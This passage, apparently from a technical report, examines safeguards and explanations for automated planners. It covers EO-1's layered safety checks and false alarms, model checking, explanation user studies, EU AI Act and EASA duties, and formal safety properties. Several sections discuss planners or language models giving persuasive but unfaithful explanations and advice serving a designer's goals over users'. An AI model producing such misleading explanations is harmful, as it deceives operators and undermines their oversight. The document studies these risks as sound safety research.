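A check before execution cannot prevent harm if the spacecraft then behaves differently from the model. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that cost more than $100 million, began flying with an onboard planner in 2003. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe how specialists in each part of the spacecraft listed the ways the new software could damage it. The team then added safeguards at several levels. For two of the hazards, they were:

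| Level | Instrument overheats from being on too long | Instrument faces the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the spacecraft's direction while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off if it stays on too long | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
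| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the spacecraft into a safe state |

For Hyperion, one of the satellite's cameras, the limit was 19 minutes.

Several layers offer much more protection than one only if they don't share the same mistakes. The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. These checks could catch a spacecraft that was not in the state the planner expected, but they copied any error in the model. In the example that Cichy and colleagues print, the comments require the camera's cover to be open for a calibration, while the planner's model and the generated check both require it to be closed. Either the comments or the model must be wrong, and comparing the model with the check would not reveal the error.

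In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues describe a safety monitor that they wrote for testing without using the planner's or the executive's model. It read the software's commands and checked them only for violations of the safety and operating rules. The automated tests covered more than six years of simulated operations in six months. The team also planned a "shadow" stage, in which the software would run on the spacecraft with its commands blocked so that people could inspect them first.

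### Safeguards that went off by mistake

Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe four anomalies in flight:

| Date | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | A timing bug made a successful image-processing step appear to have failed | The software cancelled the analysis of the image |
| 15 July 2004 | The executive's model required the wrong voltage before switching on the radio | The executive did not start sending images to Earth |
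| 31 January 2005 | Operators had switched the radio on by hand for an extra contact | The planner dropped the next scheduled contact |
| 26 February 2005 | A busy processor failed to register that a cover had closed | The executive repeated the command to close it |

None of these situations endangered the satellite, so all four responses were false alarms. The responses were cautious, and the mission lost some time and data but no hardware. In July, a second rule prevented the executive from deleting the images before it had sent them, and operators started the transmission by hand.

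The July fault was an incorrect safety rule. The executive's model required the radio to be at its normal operating voltage before it could be switched on, but the radio reaches that voltage only once it is on. The tests had missed this because the testbed had no radio, and its simulator always supplied the operating voltage. Tran and colleagues report that modelling errors were the most common kind of anomaly. They fixed the July fault by deleting the rule, and the January fault by deleting another.

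### What a counterexample explains

A counterexample shows how a model could lead to harm, which the 2017 list of questions does not cover. Suppose an engineer checks the faulty rover model against the rule that the arm must never be out at the rock. With the photograph as the goal, the model checker returns the plan "drive, photograph" and shows that the first action breaks the rule, along with the facts that were true at that moment. A contrastive explanation would have revealed the problem only if an operator had asked about the arm.

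The counterexample doesn't identify the missing precondition or show whether the rule is right, and there may be other unsafe plans. The rule here should apply only while the rover is driving, and it works as written only because the model has no action for unfolding the arm. If engineers later add one so that the rover can drill, the check will reject a harmless plan that drives with the arm stowed and unfolds it at the rock.

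An outdated rule is more dangerous when the model satisfies it, because the check then produces no counterexample that would lead engineers to reconsider the rule. If Opportunity's engineers had, after the 2008 stall, kept a model that required "arm stowed" before every drive, that model would have passed a check against the old rule.

### Repairing a faulty model

Software can suggest repairs if engineers supply plans that the model should accept and plans that it should reject. Suppose the rover's model must accept "stow, drive, photograph" and reject "drive, photograph", and the software may add one fact to the preconditions of one action. It could satisfy both examples by requiring "arm stowed" either before driving or before taking the photograph. The second repair would still allow "drive, stow, photograph", in which the rover drives with its arm out. If the engineers add this plan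 to the ones the model should reject, only the correct repair remains. The quality of the repair therefore depends on the examples, which only someone who knows the arm rule could have chosen.

Some faults make a model too simple without breaking any written rule. Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, in *Risk-Aware HTN Planning Domain Models for Autonomous Vehicles and Satellites*, argue that developers often build models ad hoc, and that models made for testing planners leave out risk. They revised a well-known satellite model that allowed only one instrument to be on at a time. In their version, a satellite can switch on a third instrument while two others are running. This takes 15 units of time with 95% probability, but 400 units with 5% probability because the power may fail. The average is

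0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 400 = 34.25

Switching the other two off before switching the third on takes two steps of 15 units each, 30 in total. A planner given only the usual time will run all three instruments together, while one that minimises the average time will switch two off. The probabilities are assumptions, but they show how an omission can change the plan. A validator would accept either plan, so finding this fault takes someone who knows how the power system behaves.

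Engineers can also ask a language model to draft the PDDL from a written description, then apply the same checks to the draft. A parser can catch incorrect syntax, trial runs with a planner can expose unreachable goals, and a model checker can look for unsafe plans. But if the description omits the arm rule, the draft may well omit it too. Asking the same language model to write the safety rules from the same description would repeat the weakness of Earth Observing-1's generated checks, because one omission could affect both the planning model and the rules used to test it. It would be safer to get the rules from people who know the hardware, as the Deep Space 1 team did when it asked spacecraft engineers to review its requirements.

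### Do these checks make explanation unnecessary?

There is a good case for relying on checks and safeguards alone. They apply to every plan, including those that no person reads before execution, and they work whether or not the operators understand the planner. On Earth Observing-1, only software could have stopped a dangerous command between contacts with the ground. Model checking also exposed the kind of deadlock that later stopped the Remote Agent, and no explanation of the Remote Agent's plans could have exposed it. Once engineers have written a correct rule against a hazard and built a reliable way to enforce it, explaining the plan to an operator adds little protection against that hazard.

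The case is weaker when a rule is missing or wrong, since each of these checks compares the plan or the spacecraft with something people wrote. A puzzling plan or an unexpected alarm may be the first sign of such an error, and people need to know the cause before they change anything. Tran and colleagues deleted two constraints from Earth Observing-1's models, which was reasonable because they had established that neither was protecting the satellite. If they had misread the alarms, they might have removed a safeguard it needed. They found the causes in log files and recorded telemetry, without any software for answering questions about plans, so their experience better supports keeping detailed records of what the software did than building the explanation tools planning researchers have proposed.

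## Experiments with people who use plan explanations

The Earth Observing-1 team had to understand each false alarm before deleting a rule. Explanation software is supposed to make such judgements easier, and several research groups have tested it on people. Most measured whether participants understood an explanation, liked it, or trusted the planner more afterwards, but safety depends on whether people then reject bad plans, notice errors in the model and make better decisions.

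Suppose an operator reviews 100 rover plans, ten of which would damage the arm. An operator who approves every plan is right 90% of the time but prevents no damage. If explanations make this operator more confident, a questionnaire about confidence will show an improvement. A useful experiment therefore has to include bad plans and count how many of them people approve. It also has to count the good plans people reject, because an operator could catch all ten bad ones by rejecting every plan.

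Asking people which plans or explanations help them is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions by following step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants saw two plans for each question, picked the one they expected to help more, and were then randomly assigned one of the two to follow. Their preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people navigated maps with good, medium or bad explanations. Better explanations consistently received higher ratings, but how much they shortened people's routes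 varied from map to map.

### The smallest correction

Many of the experiments on planners concern model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the user's picture of the domain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues defined it in 2017, in the first of two papers called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They treat a model as a set of facts, such as "the battery starts with 10 units" or "driving requires a stowed arm". Let *U* be the user's model and *π* a plan that is optimal in the planner's model. Let *c*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of *π* in a model *M*, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let *c*min(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The best explanation is the one that turns *U* into a new model *U′* so as to

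minimise |*U′* Δ *U*|  subject to  *c*(*π*, *U′*) = *c*min(*U′*)

Here Δ is the set of facts that are in one model but not the other, and every change must agree with the planner's model. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the user's model.

Take the rover with the repaired model, whose planner minimises energy and returns "stow, drive, photograph". The user has three things wrong. The user doesn't know that driving requires a stowed arm, thinks the battery starts with 9 units instead of 10, and thinks stowing uses 2 units instead of 1. The software tries one correction at a time:

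| Correction to the user's model | Cheapest plan in that model | Energy the planner's plan uses there |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive, photograph (6 units) | 8 units |
| Battery starts with 10 units | Drive, photograph (6 units) | 8 units |
| Stowing uses 1 unit | Drive, photograph (6 units) | 7 units |
| Driving requires a stowed arm | Stow, drive, photograph (8 units) | 8 units |

The last correction is enough by itself, so the explanation is "driving requires a stowed arm". The user's other two mistakes remain uncorrected, but they don't affect this plan.

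After a short explanation, a valid plan can still look invalid once the user learns more. The 2017 paper uses the example of Fetch, a robot that can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. Its model requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso before any move, and the "tuck" action does both. A user who knows none of this is told only that the arm must be tucked, since that is enough to make the plan optimal in the user's understanding. If the user later learns that the torso must be down too, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan will look invalid. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a "monotonic" explanation, which no further correction can overturn, but it generally has to contain more.

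The method also requires a model of what the user believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that the original version takes this model as given, whereas in practice software would have to learn it. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that the method assumes a perfectly rational user, who would find the best plan in any model.

### When the user is right

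Now suppose the planner has the faulty model and the operator knows the arm rule. The planner returns "drive, photograph". This plan fails in the operator's model, and the smallest change that makes it optimal there is to delete the arm rule. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) defines explanations so that they can remove beliefs from the user's model as well as add them. Under this definition, the explanation would be "driving does not require a stowed arm". This accurately describes the planner's model, but an operator who believes it will approve a plan that damages the rover.

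The 2017 paper mentions that the user might negotiate a change to the planner's model, but its algorithm changes only the user's model. Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, criticises this line of work for assuming that the robot's model is correct. Caglar instead combines the usual explanation with an "excuse", a change to the planner's model that would make the user's preferred plan optimal. Excuses usually concern things a user can alter, such as a locked door. For the rover, though, the excuse would be to add "arm stowed" to the preconditions of "drive", which would correct the fault in the model. Caglar compared excuses, explanations and the combination in a study of 90 people. The three groups differed significantly only in how clear and actionable they rated what they had read, and these ratings don't show whether anyone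 would have used an excuse to repair a faulty model.

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, lists among its unanswered questions how to account for events that a system's model did not capture.

### Do people understand the corrections?

The second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, from 2018, reports the first experiments. In one, 22 students explained a robot's route to an imaginary teammate whose map was out of date. Most of those who were only asked to justify the route told the teammate every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most students gave the minimal explanations that the theory describes. So people do explain plans this way, at least when researchers give them two maps that differ.

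In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. They saw its route on an outdated map, could ask for explanations in the form of corrections to the map, and judged whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

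The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. It also provides little evidence about how well people catch bad plans. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable route but never showed them one, so a participant who trusted the robot completely would never have lost those points.

Kumar and colleagues ran a larger experiment on how to present the corrections. They gave 200 online volunteers a faulty description of a delivery problem. Half were told that planes could fly between any two places, when they could fly only between hubs, and the other half were given the wrong starting place for the package. Participants first made a plan that worked under the faulty description. The analysis excluded the 30 who failed to do this and one who failed the attention checks. The rest received an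 explanation of the error, either as diagrams with text or as text alone. They answered seven questions about it and tried to correct their plans.

| Measure | Diagrams | Text only | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | Yes |
| Participants who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | No |
| Average time to correct it | 203 s | 251 s | No |

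Diagrams improved understanding, but the evidence that they improved the plans is weak. The paper also gives the sample for its significance test of understanding as 193 people, although only 169 were in the analysis. More worryingly, about a third of all participants failed to correct their plan after reading what was wrong with it. Eleven of them had answered at least six of the seven questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues suspect typing errors, which is plausible, but typing errors in a real plan can also do damage.

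In both experiments, the planner was always right and the person was always wrong. The experiments tested whether people can learn from a planner. Such learning is useful when an operator has an old map, but it doesn't address the rover's missing rule.

### Questions about alternatives and conflicting goals

The evidence on contrastive questions is more limited. Krarup and colleagues tested their service with users, who asked an average of about five questions each. They report that users came to understand the plans better and wanted deeper explanations. They call the evaluation qualitative because it relies on observing people use the software. Better understanding might help someone reject a bad plan, but that would need a separate test.

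Researchers have tested explanations of conflicting goals more rigorously. When a user asks why a plan leaves out a goal, the software lists the goals that the user would have to give up to include it. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could ask such questions with people who couldn't. Each group had 50 people for each of three tasks: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and collecting data with a Mars rover. Each goal was worth points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find a combination worth as many as possible. High scores earned a bonus.

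The explanations helped significantly throughout the family task, and from about the 15th minute in the delivery task. In the rover task, the group with explanations was ahead at first, but the other group caught up and the overall difference was not significant. Participants still rated the explanations equally helpful in all three tasks, at about 6 out of 7, so ratings alone would not have revealed the weaker result in the rover task.

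The results may also make the explanations look somewhat more helpful than they are. Eifler and colleagues removed anyone who had access to the explanations but never asked a question, which probably left the more diligent people in that group.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, gave a harder version of the family task to 131 people. Half chose questions from a list and got answers written from fixed templates, while the other half could type questions freely and a language model phrased the answers. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment tested only the wording and the conversation. The language-model group averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the template group 20.5, not a significant difference. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found the best combination. However, the language-model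 group rated the explanations significantly more helpful.

### Accepting or rejecting a plan

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 online volunteers to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half the plans from their language-model planner were wrong, which makes this the experiment most relevant to safety. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a significant improvement. Their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

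This result is less encouraging than it looks because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and truthfully stated in each one whether the plan was right. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. Participants given explanations therefore read the answer before judging the plan, while the others judged it unaided and learned the answer afterwards. Even so, 12% of the judgements made with explanations were wrong.

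A planner with a faulty model could not supply such explanations, because it would describe its own bad plan as correct.

Chen and colleagues also let participants ask the language model to rewrite part of a plan. Trust rose slightly and accuracy fell slightly, to 1.38 out of 2. Neither change was significant, but the researchers suspect that some people assumed a revised plan must be better.

### Following advice against one's own interest

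The best evidence that explanations can lead people to worse choices also comes from planning. Caglar divided 120 online volunteers into three groups and asked them to choose routes for robots in six scenarios. In each scenario, the robot recommended a route that passed advertisements, and the participant had to wait while they played. Another route always reached the goal safely without advertisements. Three scenarios also included a tempting route that the robot could not physically follow, for instance because of spilled water.

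One group received no explanations. Another received the robot's reasons, such as "the robot can't move through water" and "this is one of the shortest routes". The third group received the robot's reasons and was also told the designer's: the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements and had placed obstacles to make it do so.

| | No explanation | Robot's reasons | Robot's and designer's reasons |
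|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (average score) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer (average score) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the advert-free route, when there were two routes | – | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the advert-free route, when there were three | – | 35% | 9.2% |
| Chose the route the robot could not follow | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |

The robot's reasons nearly halved the number of failed routes. Model reconciliation is meant to bring this kind of benefit, since participants had not known what the robot couldn't do. The designer's reasons made people trust both the robot and the designer more, but also made them much less likely to take the route that would have saved them time. Several participants who had read only the robot's reasons complained that they didn't understand why it kept choosing the adverts. They were more confused than the third group but made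 better choices by Caglar's measure.

That measure assumes that participants wanted to save time. Watching an advert took only a few seconds, and some participants wrote that they had chosen the adverts because the designer wanted them to. Caglar thinks that they understood the designer's goal so well that they adopted it. If so, they weren't deceived, and whether the advice they accepted was "wrong" depends on whose goal it is judged against. The result still matters for safety-critical work, where operators must apply requirements that the planner may lack. A clear explanation of why a plan suits its designer might persuade them to set those requirements aside. The experiment makes this plausible when the stakes are low, but doesn't show that people would do the same with an expensive rover.

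### Fluent answers and the planner's reasons

In Caglar's experiment, the robot and designer groups read only true information. An explanation can also be persuasive but unfaithful, giving reasons other than those that determined the plan. This risk has grown now that language models phrase the explanations.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, errors can enter through the language models. One translates the user's question into a formal query, conventional software works out which goals conflict, and another language model puts the result into ordinary English. The conflict software is as reliable as the planning model, but the family task had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal ways of resolving them, so the second language model has to select and summarise. The researchers did not measure whether the summaries were correct, which they considered outside the scope of their paper, but they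 checked 100 of the translated questions and found 91 correct. In some of the errors, a question that needed the conflict software went straight to the model that writes the answers. The researchers report that these failures typically led users to ask for clarification, but a wrong answer produced this way may sound as fluent as the others, which gives users less reason to ask.

In the earlier example where the rover has the correct model and only 6 units of energy, 1 too few for the safe plan, a language model might write, "The rock is too far away for the rover to reach." This is persuasive but false, since the rover can stow its arm and get there with 1 unit left. The language model might instead write, "The rover could take the photograph if it left its arm out." This faithfully describes a way to make the task solvable, but following it would damage the arm. Faithful explanations therefore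 protect the user from invented reasons but can still contain unsafe advice.

Software could catch the first of these statements by running the planner with reaching the rock as the only goal. More generally, developers can use the planner to test any claim about which goals are possible together, and can display the formal answer beside the English one. Neither precaution would reveal a faulty planning model.

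### From volunteers to mission controllers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer. Eifler and colleagues explain that experts are hard to recruit for such basic research, partly because the technology is still abstract and far from application. They also had to design tasks that volunteers could finish in under an hour and that were hard enough for explanations to be useful, but not so hard that people gave up.

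Some of the findings probably apply to engineers too. Everyone makes slips, and there is no obvious reason to expect engineers' ratings to predict their performance much better than volunteers' ratings did. The size of any benefit is much less certain. On Eifler and colleagues' rover task, people who had already used the tool for another task often did better than newcomers, so trained staff may gain more from explanations than the participants did on average. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of diagrams in correcting plans was larger among people with a background in computing (79.3% against 58.5%), though still not significant.

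Experts differ from volunteers most in what they know. A volunteer learns the rules of the task from the researchers, so the planner's model is right by definition and the volunteer has no independent knowledge to check it with. A mission controller may know that the arm must be stowed, and a traffic engineer may know that a sensor always undercounts, so they have a much better chance of recognising a wrong model from an explanation. But they may also have seen the planner make hundreds of good plans over several months, which could make them less inclined to question the next one. A half-hour experiment can't reproduce that effect. Reports from real users, such as the science planners who gave JPL feedback on Crosscheck, come from the right people but lack a comparison group.

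Teams that already hold rehearsals could fill part of this gap. In an exercise like the one JPL held before Perseverance's onboard planner took over, a team could remove one rule from the planner's model without telling the operators. The team could then give explanations to only half the operators and count how many in each half stop the plan.

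## What European law and aviation guidance ask of explanations

European law requires suppliers of some AI systems to help people understand what those systems produce, but it does not require anyone to test whether operators notice when a rule is removed from a planner. The main text is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which applies across most of the economy. Aviation has its own regulator, whose guidance gives more detail on who needs an explanation and when.

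The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The supplier of a planner must therefore determine whether the planner is an AI system and, if so, whether its use is high-risk.

### Is a planner an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A planner does more than execute such rules, because it also works out something that nobody wrote down, even though people usually write every rule in its domain model. In the earlier junction example, engineers specified that a stage must last between 10 and 120 seconds, and the planner decided when to end each stage so that the queue fell below 20 vehicles. The preamble also mentions systems that reason from a symbolic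 representation of a task, which fairly describes a planner reading PDDL.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes an entry covering expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation".

A supplier could reasonably argue that its planner falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition, which classify a traditional chess program as ordinary software because it searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules. Many planners search in much the same way. However, the Act's wording fits planners better than the chess example does, so relying on the example would be risky. No court has settled the point.

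### Is a traffic planner a safety component?

Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The deployments described earlier were in Britain, where the Act does not apply, but this entry would cover the same planner if a supplier sold it to a city in the EU for use as a safety component.

Since July 2026, a component has counted as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure could endanger them. The European Parliament and Council excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

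The traffic planner probably does not meet the purpose test, because its goal is to shorten queues. The failure test is harder to apply because the signals' own limits prevent conflicting greens, but a faulty plan can still let a queue grow back onto a fast road or delay an ambulance.

The Commission published examples in May 2026 with the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Four of the European Commission's examples bear on the planner:

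| System | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Directly affects road safety |
| Controls traffic and gives some road users priority | A malfunction could cause gridlock, block ambulances or make accidents more likely |
| Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing itself | Provides insight without directly protecting anyone |
| Forecasts demand on an electricity grid | Other equipment handles the core safety functions |

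The planner closely matches the first two. It changes the lights, whereas the forecast in the electricity example changes nothing by itself. This difference weakens any argument the supplier could make from that example that the signals handle the core safety functions separately. The supplier also gains little from the fact that the signals would work without the planner. The Commission cites this kind of independence as a reason why traffic analytics is not a safety component, but it describes a system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges as an "additional safety component" that is not needed to manage the bridge.

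A planner that changes traffic lights from live data is therefore likely to be high-risk. The arrangement used before the Huddersfield concert, in which engineers edited the strategy and uploaded it themselves, is less clearly so. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reads the draft guidelines as meaning that human oversight alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The examples also predate the July definition, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

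### What the supplier would have to provide

The Act distinguishes the provider (here, the planner's supplier) from the deployer (the traffic authority). Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must supply instructions and make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 12 requires automatic logs.

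For the traffic planner, these duties might lead to the following:

| Duty | What the supplier could provide |
|---|---|
| State the tested accuracy and what may reduce it | How far predicted clearing times differed from real ones, and how many minutes ahead the predictions hold |
| Describe foreseeable risks | A sensor that undercounts a queue, or a queue that reaches a fast road |
| Specify the input data | The vehicle counts and turn rates the planner needs, and how recent they must be |
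| Help operators interpret the output | A display of the plan's expected effect on each road |
| Let operators intervene | A command that returns the junctions to their usual timings |
| Keep logs | The problem instance, the plan and the signal changes, with times |

Much of this would be more useful against a faulty sensor than an explanation of a particular plan would. An operator who has read that a type of sensor undercounts has a reason to check the camera before accepting that a road is nearly empty.

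The duty to explain individual plans is much vaguer. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A supplier could reasonably conclude that a readable plan and a good display are enough. Article 13 does not specifically require software that answers contrastive questions, nor does it require the supplier to show that the domain model is readable. However, the technical documentation for regulators must cover the system's general logic and main assumptions.

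The planner would also be exempt from most of the Act's rules on data. Those rules mainly concern training data, and a hand-written domain model has none. For such systems, the Act applies its quality rules only to test data. The turn rates and vehicle counts that the planner reads on each run fall under a separate duty in Article 26, which makes the deployer responsible for the relevance of any input data it controls. A city's traffic authority usually owns the sensors, so it would bear most of this responsibility.

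### Drivers and pedestrians

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output has significantly affected them. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, they can ask the deployer what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. This covers, for example, someone refused credit by a bank on the basis of an AI system's score. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a European consumer organisation, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge the decision.

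Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic. A pedestrian who waits two minutes at every crossing therefore has no right under the Act to know why. An explanation after the event would come too late to prevent an accident, which limits the exclusion's effect on safety. But the exclusion removes one way for a traffic authority to learn that its planner's goal leaves out pedestrians.

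### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now depend on the kind of system:

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
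| Uses listed in Annex III, including safety components in road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, if it is high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use or on sale when the duties start | Only after a significant change in design |
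| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

A city that starts using the traffic planner in 2028 would need a compliant version from the beginning. If it started in early 2027, the supplier and the city would normally have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change to the design would end this grace period early, but it is unclear what counts as a significant change for a planner. Solving a new problem instance every few minutes is surely normal use, but a new domain model that gives the planner different actions looks like a design change, even if the search program stays the same.

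The machinery rules would probably not affect the calibration planner described earlier, since it schedules measurements while the machine is out of production. They could affect a planner that controls a robot near people.

For civil aviation, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, rather than imposing the duties directly on aircraft equipment. The provisions that create this obligation have applied since 27 July 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but they set no compliance date for manufacturers.

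### The aviation agency's approach

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference base the work on the second issue of its AI concept paper (2024). The paper is guidance and is not yet binding.

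The second issue and the 2025 proposal both deal with data-driven AI, mainly machine learning. EASA (2026) has since released a draft third issue that adds symbolic AI, which includes planners with written models, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. Applying the second issue's objectives to such a planner therefore shows the agency's general approach, not rules that a manufacturer must already follow.

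In the concept paper, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The company seeking approval has to work out what this means for each audience. For pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users, it should:

- decide which outputs need an explanation, given the user's task;
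- present the explanation clearly, so that the user can judge whether the output is appropriate;
- match the level of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system;
- time the explanation according to the urgency of the situation and the user's needs;
- offer more detail on request;
- indicate how reliable the output is.

Other objectives concern people who do not operate the system. The company should identify these people, what they need to understand and how much expertise they have, and then document the methods that will meet those needs. It should also record the data required to explain the system's behaviour after a flight.

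### Pilots, engineers and investigators

Suppose an airliner has to divert, and an onboard planner proposes airport B, 40 minutes away, although airport A is only 25 minutes away. The planner's data lists A's runway as wet. At the aircraft's current weight, the domain model requires 2,200 metres of wet runway, and A has 2,000. Each audience needs a different account of the same decision:

| Audience | When | Useful explanation |
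|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Within seconds, before accepting the diversion | A's runway is 200 metres too short when wet |
| Engineer | During development, or after a fault in service | The rule that produced the figure of 2,200 metres, and how the plan changes if the rule or the weight changes |
| Accident investigator | After the flight | The weight and runway report the planner used, the plan it returned, what the crew saw and what they did, with times |

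An explanation meant for an engineer would be worse for the pilot than no explanation if it distracted the pilot from flying. A service that answers contrastive questions, such as why the planner chose one airport over a nearer one, may be too slow in an emergency. The developer could instead have the planner save its reason for rejecting each nearer airport, so that a short answer is ready when the pilot needs it.

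Suppose the runway report is an hour old and A has since dried, so that 1,800 metres would be enough. The explanation given to the pilot accurately states the planner's reason but is wrong about the runway. An engineer who reads the domain model will find nothing to correct. An investigator can find the error if the flight's records include the report and its time. If the developer also adds that time to the explanation ("wet at 14:00"), a pilot who knows the rain stopped at 14:10 can ask for a new report.

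These differences matter more as aircraft become more autonomous. The most autonomous systems in the draft third issue may have a remote user or none during the operation. When nobody is present to question the plan, explanations can help engineers before the flight and investigators after it, but the system's own safeguards have to handle errors during the flight.

### Faithfulness, testing and wrong explanations

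Neither the Act nor the concept paper defines when an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be "correct", but doesn't apply that word to an explanation of a particular plan. A court might still find that invented reasons don't enable anyone to interpret the output. EASA's definition comes closer because it requires reliable information, but this could mean either that the explanation matches the planner's reasoning or that it is factually correct. The explanation in the diversion example matches the planner's reasoning but is wrong about the runway.

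The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against measures they have defined in advance, but doesn't name a measure for explanations. The traffic planner's supplier could use a questionnaire asking operators how helpful the explanations are, even though ratings can stay high when explanations barely improve performance. The supplier would also assess its own system, since among the uses in Annex III, the Act currently requires outside assessors only for some biometric systems. In aviation, the company has to satisfy the regulator, which is a stronger check, but the concept paper doesn't set a minimum rate at which pilots should detect wrong explanations.

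The Act has no separate penalty for a wrong explanation either. The consequences depend on whether somebody has broken another duty or suffered harm. In the earlier case, a sensor reports 15 vehicles on a road that holds 45, and the operator is told that the planner did nothing because the road was nearly empty. If the supplier knew about such undercounting and left it out of the instructions, it has breached Article 13 and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the instructions warned of it and the city ignored the warning, the question would be whether the city had met its duties on input data and oversight. If the congestion led to a serious injury, the supplier would have to report the incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody died. If the queue cleared without harm and nobody had broken another duty, the Act would not require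 anyone to report the wrong explanation.

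## Should explanation count as a safety property?

Under the AI Act, a wrong explanation has legal consequences only if somebody has also broken another duty or suffered harm. A stricter approach would treat explanation as a safety property, so that a planner with missing or misleading explanations would count as unsafe before anything went wrong. In formal verification, a safety property is a condition that something bad never happens, a definition that explanation mostly doesn't fit. Engineers use the phrase more loosely, for any feature that safety depends on. In their sense, treating explanation as a safety property means making it a safety requirement, which a system has to meet because failing it could contribute to harm.

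### The formal definition

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that a rule permits. Let *σ* be a run, *σᵢ* its first *i* states, and *β* any way in which the run might continue from there. *P* is a safety property if, for every run *σ* that is not in *P*,

there is an *i* such that *σᵢβ* ∉ *P* for every *β*

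In words, a run that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Some rules about the rover and its operators meet this definition and others don't:

| Rule | Can the record of a run so far prove that it was broken? |
|---|---|
| The rover never drives with its arm out | Yes, as soon as it does |
| Operators eventually receive an explanation of every drive | No, the explanation may still arrive |
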